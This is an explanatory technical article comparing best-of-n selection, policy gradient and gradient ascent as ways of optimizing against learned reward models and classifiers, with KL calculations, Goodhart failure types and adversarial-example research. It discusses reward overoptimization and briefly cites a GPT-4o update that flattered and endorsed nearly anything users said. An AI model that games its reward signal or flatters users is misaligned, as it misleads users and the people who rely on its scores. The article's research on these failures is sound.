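# Following a learned scorer's gradient versus picking the best of n samples

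## Three ways to optimize against a learned scorer

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that takes an output, such as a written answer, an image or a protein design, and returns a number meant to reflect how good it is. Reward models, critics and classifiers can all serve as scorers. Engineers build scorers because the evaluation they want, such as a person's considered judgment or a laboratory measurement, is too expensive to obtain for every candidate. A scorer learns from a limited set of examples, so some of its scores are wrong, and a search for high-scoring outputs tends to find ones that are scored too high.

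An engineer can search for a high-scoring output by drawing several candidates and keeping the one with the top score, or by computing the derivative of the score and changing the output in the direction that raises it. The derivative provides far more information per query, so following it might also find the scorer's errors faster, or find worse ones. Testing this takes some care because the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models is also called a gradient method, even though it does not use the scorer's derivatives.

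### One scorer and one task

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of how developers tune language models on people's preferences, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that political positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

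From many such pairs developers train a reward model r(x, y), where x is the question and y the answer. They usually replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then fit the weights to the raters' choices under the assumption that

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Only differences in score enter it, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. One pair also leaves a good deal open. The preferred answer was correct, but it was longer and more hedged as well, and a reward model could fit the label by giving credit for length or hedging.

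The number r(x, y) is the proxy score, the quantity being optimized. The gold score represents what people want, here the judgment of a careful rater. Since raters are expensive, experimenters often substitute something cheaper. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute both scores for any answer, but this setup doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

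Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. Lambert's course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh data by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized model's proxy score improves even on fresh data but no longer tracks the goal. His example is a GPT-4o update that endorsed nearly anything users told it. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later. OpenAI had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had done well in offline benchmarks and user tests.

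### The procedures and their update rules

Every procedure here starts from a reference model p₀(y | x), the language model before optimization.

Best-of-n selection leaves that model's weights alone. It draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ from p₀ and returns

yₖ, where k = arg max r(x, yᵢ) over i = 1, …, n.

With n = 16, the reward model scores sixteen answers about the South African president, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change the choice. It works even if the scorer is available only through a web interface that returns a single number.

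Ascent on the scorer gradient requires access to the scorer's internals. For an output made of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the rule is

y ← y + η · ∂r(x, y)/∂y,

with η a small step size. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating neural networks, supplies the derivative for every coordinate of the output at once. The same derivative can train a generator. If a network with weights θ turns random noise z into an output y = g(x, z; θ), the chain rule carries the scorer gradient through the output into the weights:

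θ ← θ + η · (∂g/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂r(x, y)/∂y, averaged over draws of z.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call this the pathwise derivative estimator in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. It works only where the score varies smoothly enough with the output, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives as its main limitation.

This method is hard to apply to text because an answer is a string of discrete tokens, and no token lies a small step away from another. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem in models that fill in masked positions over several rounds. Sampling a token breaks the chain of derivatives, so the paper's method gives the reward model a mixture of the actual token's vector and a "soft" vector that derivatives can pass through, with a weight that adapts at each position.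 Relying more on the actual token's vector makes the gradient less accurate, while relying more on the soft vector makes the reward less reliable, since a reward model trained on real text has probably never received an input that lies between words.

Policy gradient also changes the generator's weights, by a different route. The model samples an answer y from its current distribution p(y | x; θ), the scorer returns a number, and the update is

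θ ← θ + η · (r(x, y) − b) · ∂ log p(y | x; θ)/∂θ.

Here b is a baseline, typically the average score, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The rule follows from the identity ∂p/∂θ = p · ∂ log p/∂θ, which turns the derivative of an average score into an average of scores times derivatives of log-probabilities. Statisticians call ∂ log p/∂θ the "score function", but the term is unrelated to the scorer. The rule doesn't use the scorer's derivative, so r can be discontinuous, y can be discrete, and a person could assign the scores by hand.

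Two refinements of the rule are common in language-model training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. This removes the incentive for a very large update. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both methods still receive one number per answer from the reward model.

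### What "gradient-based" leaves unclear

Both kinds of training are gradient ascent on θ, so either could be called "gradient-based". In PPO, backpropagation runs through the policy (the model that produces the answers) but stops at the sampled answer, so it never enters the reward model. PPO and best-of-n both use only the reward model's scores, so comparing them cannot test whether following a scorer's gradient exploits its errors more than using its scores alone.

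A scorer can work well for one procedure and poorly for another even when neither uses its gradient. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on a new accuracy benchmark, then used some of them for best-of-n sampling and PPO. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with best-of-n results but was less reliable for predicting PPO results. These could degrade badly when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, whatever its benchmark score.

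There is a complication on the other side. Where both estimators apply, they estimate the same gradient of the same average score, as Schulman and colleagues' derivation makes plain. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, build on this to argue that PPO and GRPO behave somewhat like methods that do use derivatives. Suppose that the policy's output is a mean ȳ(θ) plus random noise whose distribution does not depend on θ. Integration by parts then gives

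E[r · ∂ log p/∂θ] = (∂ȳ/∂θ)ᵀ · E[∂r/∂y].

The left side uses only numbers, while the right side contains the scorer's slope. For language models, which sample discrete tokens, the result is approximate, and the error bound grows as the policy becomes more random.

The equation narrows the contrast without removing it. The slope on the right is an average over the outputs that the policy samples, so a spike in the score much narrower than the policy's spread mostly averages out. Ascent on a single output does no such averaging and can climb the spike if it starts on the spike's slope. Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise estimator, unlike the score-function estimator, still works as the noise shrinks to zero, and that the variance of the score-function estimator often grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled. A policy gradient may therefore need a great many samples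 to find a direction that the scorer's derivative gives in one pass. The pathwise estimator also becomes noisy when the score is very rough.

### Support, and how far the outputs move

Here, a model's support means the set of outputs it produces with non-negligible probability. Support matters because a reward model is usually trained on outputs from some reference model, and its scores are least reliable outside that model's support. Best-of-n can return only outputs sampled from p₀, and it makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under p₀. If p₀ gives an absurd but high-scoring answer one time in a billion, best-of-16 gives it at most sixteen times in a billion. Gradient ascent on the output itself can reach that answer however unlikely it is under p₀.

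The usual measure of how far an optimized distribution q has moved from p₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = E[log(q(y) / p₀(y))], with y drawn from q.

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL as the amount of optimization done and gives a simple example. If a procedure keeps drawing samples until one lands in a chosen subset, the KL is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top sixteenth of outputs therefore gives a KL of log 16, about 2.77 nats.

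Best-of-16 costs less, since the best of sixteen draws lands in the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time. To find its cost, rank all outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, on which p₀ is uniform. The largest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.91. Each doubling of n then adds roughly 0.69 nats, so the number of samples needed grows quickly with distance.

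Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. As n increases, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula fails there because the samples repeat. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and a δ of one in a million. Long essays easily meet that condition, but a question that the model usually answers with "Cyril Ramaphosa" may not, because one output has a high probability.

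Developers often also include KL in the training objective, maximizing the expected score minus β times the KL from p₀. The exact optimum is p₀(y) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled to sum to 1, which is called exponential tilting. Any output that has zero probability under p₀ still has zero probability after tilting.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds.

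- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and choosing a high proxy chooses some noise too. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.
- Extremal: the optimized outputs leave the region where the proxy's relation to the goal held. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers, and which goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
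- Causal: someone changes the measure, or one of its causes, in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters test marks has taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. In the (perhaps legendary) case from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional failure is the mildest. Gao and colleagues show that, with well-behaved noise, the gold score still rises with the proxy under this failure, only more slowly, so a falling gold score needs another explanation. They attribute most of the downturn in their experiments to extremal failure, and they did not expect adversarial failure from the models of 2022. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this taxonomy, arguing that the adversarial category is very broad and that the regressional one hardly resembles what Goodhart's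 original law described.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional and extremal failures require only selection, while causal failure requires intervention. This distinction is close to the one between best-of-n and following the scorer's gradient. When a model writes without being pushed toward length, its long answers may be long because they contain more information. If so, selecting for length also selects for information to some extent. An edit that adds only length breaks this link. Policy gradient falls between the two methods because each step reweights sampled answers, but after many steps the model may sample answers that the reference model practically never gave. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, applying it to selection on a correlated feature as well.

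### What to hold equal in a comparison

To judge whether one procedure exploits a scorer more than another, we need to compare them at an equal value of some measure. KL is the common choice, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods. Some changes to a model add KL without changing the proxy or gold score, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly with little KL. In their experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, but the two looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. KL is hardly usable for ascent on a single output, because a procedure that always returns the same y has a KL of −log p₀(y), which is infinite if the reference model cannot produce y.

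Proxy score is available for every procedure, and each of them raises it. Comparing the procedures at equal proxy score shows how much gold score comes with a given apparent gain. Comparing them at equal compute is more practical, but compute is harder to count than it looks. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* reports that the pathwise and score-function estimators need the same order of compute per sample, but best-of-n has to generate n samples for every question, while training uses its compute in advance.

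A gradient method gets far more feedback per scorer query than best-of-n, which gets a single number. If each token has a vector of 4,096 entries, the width Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B, a backward pass through a 50-token answer returns 204,800 partial derivatives.

Comparing procedures at equal proxy scores can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them at equal numbers of queries. Suppose two procedures trace the same curve of gold score against proxy score, which rises and then falls, but one needs fewer queries to move along it. They are equally safe at equal proxy scores, but at equal numbers of queries the faster one looks better before the peak and worse after it.

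## A worked model: the same error met by gradient and by selection

In a model simple enough to solve by hand, following the scorer's gradient and picking the best of n samples lose the same share of their gains to the scorer's error. The shares differ when the error has a different shape, or when one procedure moves much further than the other.

An output x in this model is a list of d numbers, and the reference model draws each number independently from a standard normal distribution. There is only one question, so it needs no symbol. The gold score, or quality, is u·x, where u is a direction of length 1. The proxy score is

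s(x) = (u + w)·x,

where w is another direction of length 1, perpendicular to u. If u·x measures how accurate an answer is, w·x might measure how long it is, and the scorer gives as much credit for length as for accuracy. Quality and error are independent and each has variance 1, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Given two random outputs, this scorer ranks the better one higher 75% of the time.

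### Best-of-16 against a shift of equal KL

The largest of sixteen standard normal draws averages 1.766, so best-of-16 raises the score by 1.766 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the score's variance, so each supplies half of the gain on average, and quality rises by about 1.25.

The scorer gradient is u + w at every output. Moving each output by t(u + w) shifts the distribution without changing its shape, and raises the score by 2t and the quality by t. Shifting a standard normal distribution by a distance ℓ produces a KL divergence of ℓ²/2 nats from the original. Here the distance is t√2, so the KL is t². Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.835 nats, which the shift matches at t = √1.835 ≈ 1.3547. At that t, the score rises by about 2.71 and the quality by about 1.35.

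Half of the proxy score gain from either procedure is error. At equal proxy scores they give the same quality, and at equal KL the shift gives a slightly higher proxy score and slightly higher quality. Best-of-16 does worse at equal KL because some of its KL comes from narrowing the distribution. A shift could raise the average score by the same amount with 1.56 nats. The other 0.28 nats come from shrinking the spread of scores to about 54% of its original size.

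### The most that any procedure can gain

No procedure can raise the score further than the shift does at the same KL. To see why, take any distribution q whose KL from the reference model p₀ is K, and any function f of the output. Then

E_q[f] ≤ K + log E_p₀[e^f].

The right side minus the left side equals the KL of q from p₀ exponentially tilted by f, and KL is never negative. Now let f be λ times the score's excess over its average under p₀, with λ > 0. For a normal score with standard deviation σ, the last term equals λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

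gain ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = √2 and K = 1.835, this limit is 2.71. The shift reaches the limit, and best-of-16 reaches 92% of it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this short proof in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and add that the amount of preference data sets a second upper limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the bound for all scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. He points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the bound, though a score with heavier tails can.

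The bound also applies to quality and error separately. Each has a standard deviation of 1, so at 1.835 nats the mean of either can change by at most 1.92. A perfect scorer would put the whole shift along u and raise mean quality by 1.92, whereas the flawed scorer raises it by 1.35, or 71% as much.

Developers who train with a KL penalty fix the penalty β rather than the KL, so in this model the loss appears as extra KL instead of lower quality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula for the quality lost by tilting toward a proxy instead of the gold score at the same β. The scorer's error enters the formula through e^(error/β), so the loss can grow quickly as β shrinks. When the error is independent of quality, as it is here, the formula gives zero loss. Both scorers raise quality by 1/β, but the flawed one moves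 the model 1/β² nats from the reference model, twice as far as the perfect one.

### Why best-of-n resembles exponential tilting

Multiplying a normal density by e^(t·s(x)) and renormalizing it moves its centre by t(u + w) without changing its shape. Shifting the density this way is therefore the same as exponentially tilting it, which gives the exact optimum of KL-penalized training when t = 1/β.

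Best-of-n has a similar form. Let F(s) be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score below s. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n density as

n · F(s(x))ⁿ⁻¹ · p₀(x).

Since F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ equals e^((n−1)·log F(s)), this is also an exponential tilt, with log F(s) in place of s. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) concludes that best-of-n implicitly solves a KL-penalized problem with a reshaped score. It also describes a textbook method that produces the ordinary tilt by selection alone. If the score has a known maximum, the method accepts each draw with probability e^((s − maximum)/β) and otherwise discards it. The accepted draws follow the tilt exactly, but few draws are accepted when β is small.

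The reshaping matters most for extreme scores. An output with an average score becomes 2,048 times rarer under best-of-16, but only about 6 times rarer under the tilt with the same KL. At two standard deviations above average, best-of-16 makes an output about 11 times as likely, and the tilt makes it about 7 times as likely. At five standard deviations, best-of-16 makes an output about 16 times as likely, which is its limit, while the tilt makes it about 2,300 times as likely.

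*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that for single outputs, best-of-n and the tilt give the same distribution only if log F(s) is a straight line up to some maximum score. Normal scores don't satisfy this. However, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) finds that the expected scores of the two methods converge as the output grows longer, assuming that the model draws every token independently, the score is a sum over tokens, and n = e^K, with K growing in proportion to the output's length.

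Their argument relies on a lemma that needs neither assumption. If a procedure stays within the KL budget and its average score falls short of the tilt's by ε, its KL from the tilt is at most tε. In the worked model, best-of-16 falls short by 0.212, so its KL from the tilt is at most 1.355 × 0.212, or about 0.29 nats. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the convergence result to outputs whose tokens depend on earlier ones and whose score adds up over neighbouring tokens. They show that the KL between the two distributions, divided by the output's length, goes to zero as the output gets longer, though the total KL need not.

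Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that best-of-n behaves like a tilt with a penalty β of roughly σ/√(2 log n), before a correction for small n. For n = 16, this formula gives β = 0.60, while the tilt with the same KL in the worked model has β = 0.74. For n = 60,000, the two values are closer, at 0.30 and 0.32.

Which procedure looks better at equal KL depends on the measure. The tilt has the highest average score by construction. Gui and colleagues use the win rate, the chance that an output scores higher than a fresh one from the reference model. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94.1% for n = 16, while the tilt in the worked model wins 91.2%. The best possible policy on this measure, which tilts by F(s) rather than s, beats best-of-n by at most one percentage point.

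Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared language models with the theoretical limit at summarizing posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model, and at answering harmful prompts safely, using a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every n from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the researchers searched widely over training settings and reported the best runs. So the near-equivalence holds for the distribution that KL-penalized reinforcement learning aims at, but real training runs may end up far from that distribution. They measured only the score, so the results don't show which method lost more quality to the scorer's errors.

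### When one procedure can go much further

Best-of-n and the gradient differ most in how many nats they can reach. Let d be 1,000. A typical output has a length of about √1,000, or 31.6, and a shift of that length amounts to d/2 = 500 nats. If u + w is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate moves by only one standard deviation. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 makes this shift in 224 steps. Best-of-n would need about e^501 samples to reach 500 nats, and with 60,000 samples it reaches about 10.

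With a linear quality, going further does no harm. At 500 nats the quality has risen by 22.4, half of the score gain as before. Suppose instead that the quality is

u·x − 0.1(w·x)².

If w·x is length, this means length barely matters in the usual range but ruins an answer at the extremes. Tests on the reference model's outputs would hardly reveal the change, since the correlation between score and quality drops only from 0.707 to 0.700. After a shift by t(u + w), average quality changes by t − 0.1t².

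| KL in nats | Score gain from the shift | Quality gain from the shift | Samples best-of-n needs for this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.835 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 60,000 |
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 7 × 10⁴³ |
| 500 | 44.7 | −27.6 | 4 × 10²¹⁷ |

In the first two rows, best-of-n gains nearly the same quality as the shift (1.13 for 16 samples and about 2.15 for 60,000). The scorer is equally misleading for both at a given distance. Only the gradient can reach the distances where quality collapses, and the score rises all the way there. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the linear model's regressional failure has become an extremal one.

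The shift can move far from the reference model with little compute, which is an advantage if one knows where to stop. At 25 nats, it achieves higher quality than best-of-n does with any practical number of samples. Choosing that point requires measuring quality far from the reference model, because the proxy score rises at the same rate before and after it.

### Narrow peaks, with and without a slope

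A scorer may also be badly wrong in one small region. Suppose it gives a very high score to a patch of worthless outputs, which together have a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the reference model. Suppose also that the score slopes up toward the patch from a long way off, steeply enough to outweigh the rest of the score. Gradient ascent then ends up in the patch from most starting points. Best-of-1,000 returns an output from the patch only if one of its thousand draws lands there, which happens about 0.1% of the time, regardless of the slope. Still, a service that used best-of-1,000 to answer a million questions a day would return about a thousand worthless answers daily.

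If we remove the slope, the score near the patch no longer rises toward it. A reward model that overrates any answer containing one odd phrase would have an error like this. Gradient ascent can then enter the patch only by accident, because no derivative outside it points toward it. Best-of-n can still land there, and its chance of doing so rises from 0.1% with 1,000 samples to 63% with 1,000,000.

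Policy gradient is exposed to both errors. It climbs broad slopes, and if it samples the isolated patch even occasionally, later samples come from that patch more and more often.

### Repeated selection

One round of best-of-n can multiply a probability by at most n, but repeated rounds can exceed that limit. Suppose a model learns to produce the best-of-n distribution in a single draw, and an engineer then applies best-of-n to the new model. If F(s) is the chance that one draw from the original model scores below s, the chance that the best of n draws scores below s is F(s)ⁿ in the first round and F(s) to the power n² in the second. After k perfectly learned rounds, the result is the same as best-of-nᵏ from the original model.

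Ten rounds of best-of-16 therefore equal best-of-16¹⁰, or about 10¹² samples, but take only 160 samples per training example. The rounds don't use the scorer's gradient, yet ten of them bring the model to 26.7 nats, and each further round adds about 2.8. In the example where extreme length ruins an answer, ten rounds come close to the peak of quality, and forty rounds push the average quality below where it started. Five rounds raise the chance of hitting the isolated patch from one in a million to about 65%.

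*BOND* (2024) trains language models this way, by repeatedly teaching a model to imitate the best of n outputs from an "anchor" model that follows it with a lag. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes the anchor's update as an exponential moving average. In *BOND*'s experiments, the score kept improving with the moving anchor and n = 2 or 4, but soon stopped improving when the model imitated a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16. The trade-off between score and KL was essentially the same in both cases, as the nᵏ calculation would suggest.

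Perfect learning is a strong assumption, however. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the winning answers alone improved it only marginally, so they trained on the best and worst of each batch together. A finite training set can also miss rare outputs. With 10,000 examples of best-of-16, there is about an 85% chance that no draw in the first round lands in the patch. The model then has no examples of the patch to learn from, though it may still produce outputs there by generalizing.

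### What the model leaves out

With normally distributed quality and error, pairwise accuracy determines how much of the gain is lost. A scorer with 75% accuracy always loses half. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also derives a relation between accuracy and overoptimization from normal distributions, but reports that reward models with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome of optimization was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show where in the ranking a scorer goes wrong. Agreement with the gold standard on highly ranked answers was more informative for PPO, while agreement in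 the middle ranks was more informative for best-of-n.

The model also assumes a single question, a score with a constant slope, and a generator that follows its update exactly. A language model trained on many questions may apply what it learns from one to another, which can help or hurt, and sampling noise and limited data keep it from matching the tilt.

The linear model's constant slope hides an important difference between the procedures. The error makes up half of both the score's variance and its slope in that model, but a trained network's error can be small in one and large in the other. Suppose d is still 1,000, with u + w spread evenly, and the score gains a ripple of 0.01·sin(100xᵢ) for every coordinate xᵢ. Together the ripples add only 0.05 to a variance of 2, so they account for about 0.06 of best-of-16's score gain, and quality still rises by about 1.23. But each ripple's slope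 reaches 1, compared with 0.045 for the linear part along the same coordinate.

Gradient ascent on a single output with small steps moves every coordinate to a nearby crest and stops there. The score rises by about 10 but the quality hardly improves, and the output moves a distance of only about 0.6. Image classifiers that withstand random noise but fail under small, aimed changes show a similar contrast. A generator that could only shift its whole distribution would gain nothing from the ripples, because they average out over its outputs. The same is true of a policy gradient as long as the policy's outputs stay spread out.

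## Image classifiers: gradient steps, random noise and evolution

An image classifier assigns an image a probability for each of its classes. The probability of one class can serve as the proxy score, and people's judgment of what the image shows can serve as the gold score. Researchers have compared gradients with gradient-free search on these scorers since 2013. In most of their experiments, the method changes the pixels directly, with no generator to keep the image realistic.

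The experiments use MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes).

### Tiny changes along the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified image some other label. They minimized

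c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where x is the image, r the change and l the wanted label. The loss is low when the network is confident of l, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. Their optimizer used the loss's derivatives with respect to the pixels. It succeeded on every network and every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

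Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. For one small MNIST network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of those images. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find.

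Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account. Suppose the score is linear, w·x, and no input may change by more than ε. The best change is then ε·sign(w), which raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. For a neural network they replaced w with the gradient of the training loss J at the correct label y:

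η = ε · sign(∂J(x, y)/∂x).

One backward pass gives the whole perturbation η.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours shows how much the signs matter. It has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the value Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The signed step changes the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If coin flips decide the signs instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.027. The best of a million coin-flip patterns raises the score by about 0.13. If the score is the log-odds of a class that starts at 1%, the signed step raises its probability to 99.7%, while the best coin-flip pattern raises it to 1.1%.

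On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of ordinary and altered images, a procedure now called adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. With training on images changed randomly by ±ε instead, the error rate was 86.2%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed their linear explanation. It found significantly more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions, and concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false. The one-step attack can work without that assumption, as long as the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the right direction over a short distance.

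### The √d gap between random and worst-case changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random change to an image must be than the smallest change that alters its label. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance r from the image, a straight path to it has length r divided by the cosine of the angle between the path and the shortest route. In d dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√d, so the path is about r√d long. For an image with 150,528 input values, that is about 388 times the shortest distance, though the factor varies a good deal from one random direction to another.

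They also considered a partly random search, which picks m random directions and finds the smallest combination of them that changes the label. The length of that combination is about √(d/m) times r, so a search confined to a random 1% of the dimensions finds an error only about ten times as far away as the nearest one. A method without access to the gradient therefore doesn't need to reconstruct all of it to do much better than random noise.

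If the boundary is curved, the result requires the curvature to be small. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, and their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least about 5d/m times r, the distance to the boundary. That is 500 times the distance when m is 1% of d, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction in an ImageNet-sized image. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature reliably in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly flat boundaries except where several classes met.

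Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, using a thousand images for each and values of m from d down to d/100. The average ratio of the two distances came within 10% of √(d/m) for every network, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks. They did not test values of m close to 1, so the results support the formula for partly random search better than the √d factor itself. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the theory to other kinds of random noise and reported that its predictions were also accurate for deep networks.

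### Whether the gradient finds a separate kind of error

The gap invites the conclusion that gradients uncover errors of a special kind, which ordinary testing would never meet. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue against this. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

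−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. A modest error rate far away thus implies an error some 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested this on real networks by searching for nearby errors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the image back into the permitted range after each one. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. In two-dimensional slices through an image, the error they found by adding noise and the one they found by following the gradient lay in the same connected region.

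Selection can therefore reach such a region too. With a 1% error rate, 100 noisy copies have a 63% chance of including at least one error. Following the gradient leads to a much nearer point in the region, where the change is too small to notice. By contrast, fine ripples in the score, like those in the worked model, would mostly average out under noise, so the nearest errors would be much closer than the noise error rate predicts. Ford and colleagues found little sign of this in their networks.

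A further theorem holds whatever the boundary's shape. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are as far away as this bound allows when the boundary is flat. The theorem covers only noisy copies, so the argument for clean images rests on the measurements. One adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception because it had become more resistant to small changes without doing any better in noise.

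Ford and colleagues also tested published defenses that had seemed to work because they left attackers with vanishing gradients. The defended networks did no better than undefended ones on images with Gaussian noise. The defenses had made the errors harder to find by following the gradient but had not removed them.

*The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) similarly argues that adversarial examples reduce to ordinary classification error and to inputs unlike the training data. If one classifier is 99% accurate and another, with unrelated errors, is 99.9% accurate, about ten in eleven of their disagreements are mistakes by the weaker one. A commenter objected that a close-up of the sun labeled "cat" is a mistake but not an adversarial example, because it is far from any image an attacker would start with. That distinction matters for security, but much less to someone who is simply maximizing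 the "cat" score, because they will end up with the sun if it scores high enough.

### Evolved images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for high-scoring images without starting from a photograph. Their evolutionary algorithm needs only the classifier's output. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, picks one of these at random and mutates it. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any class, it replaces that image. This is repeated selection, as in the worked model, but mutation also produces images that the first generation had practically no chance of containing.

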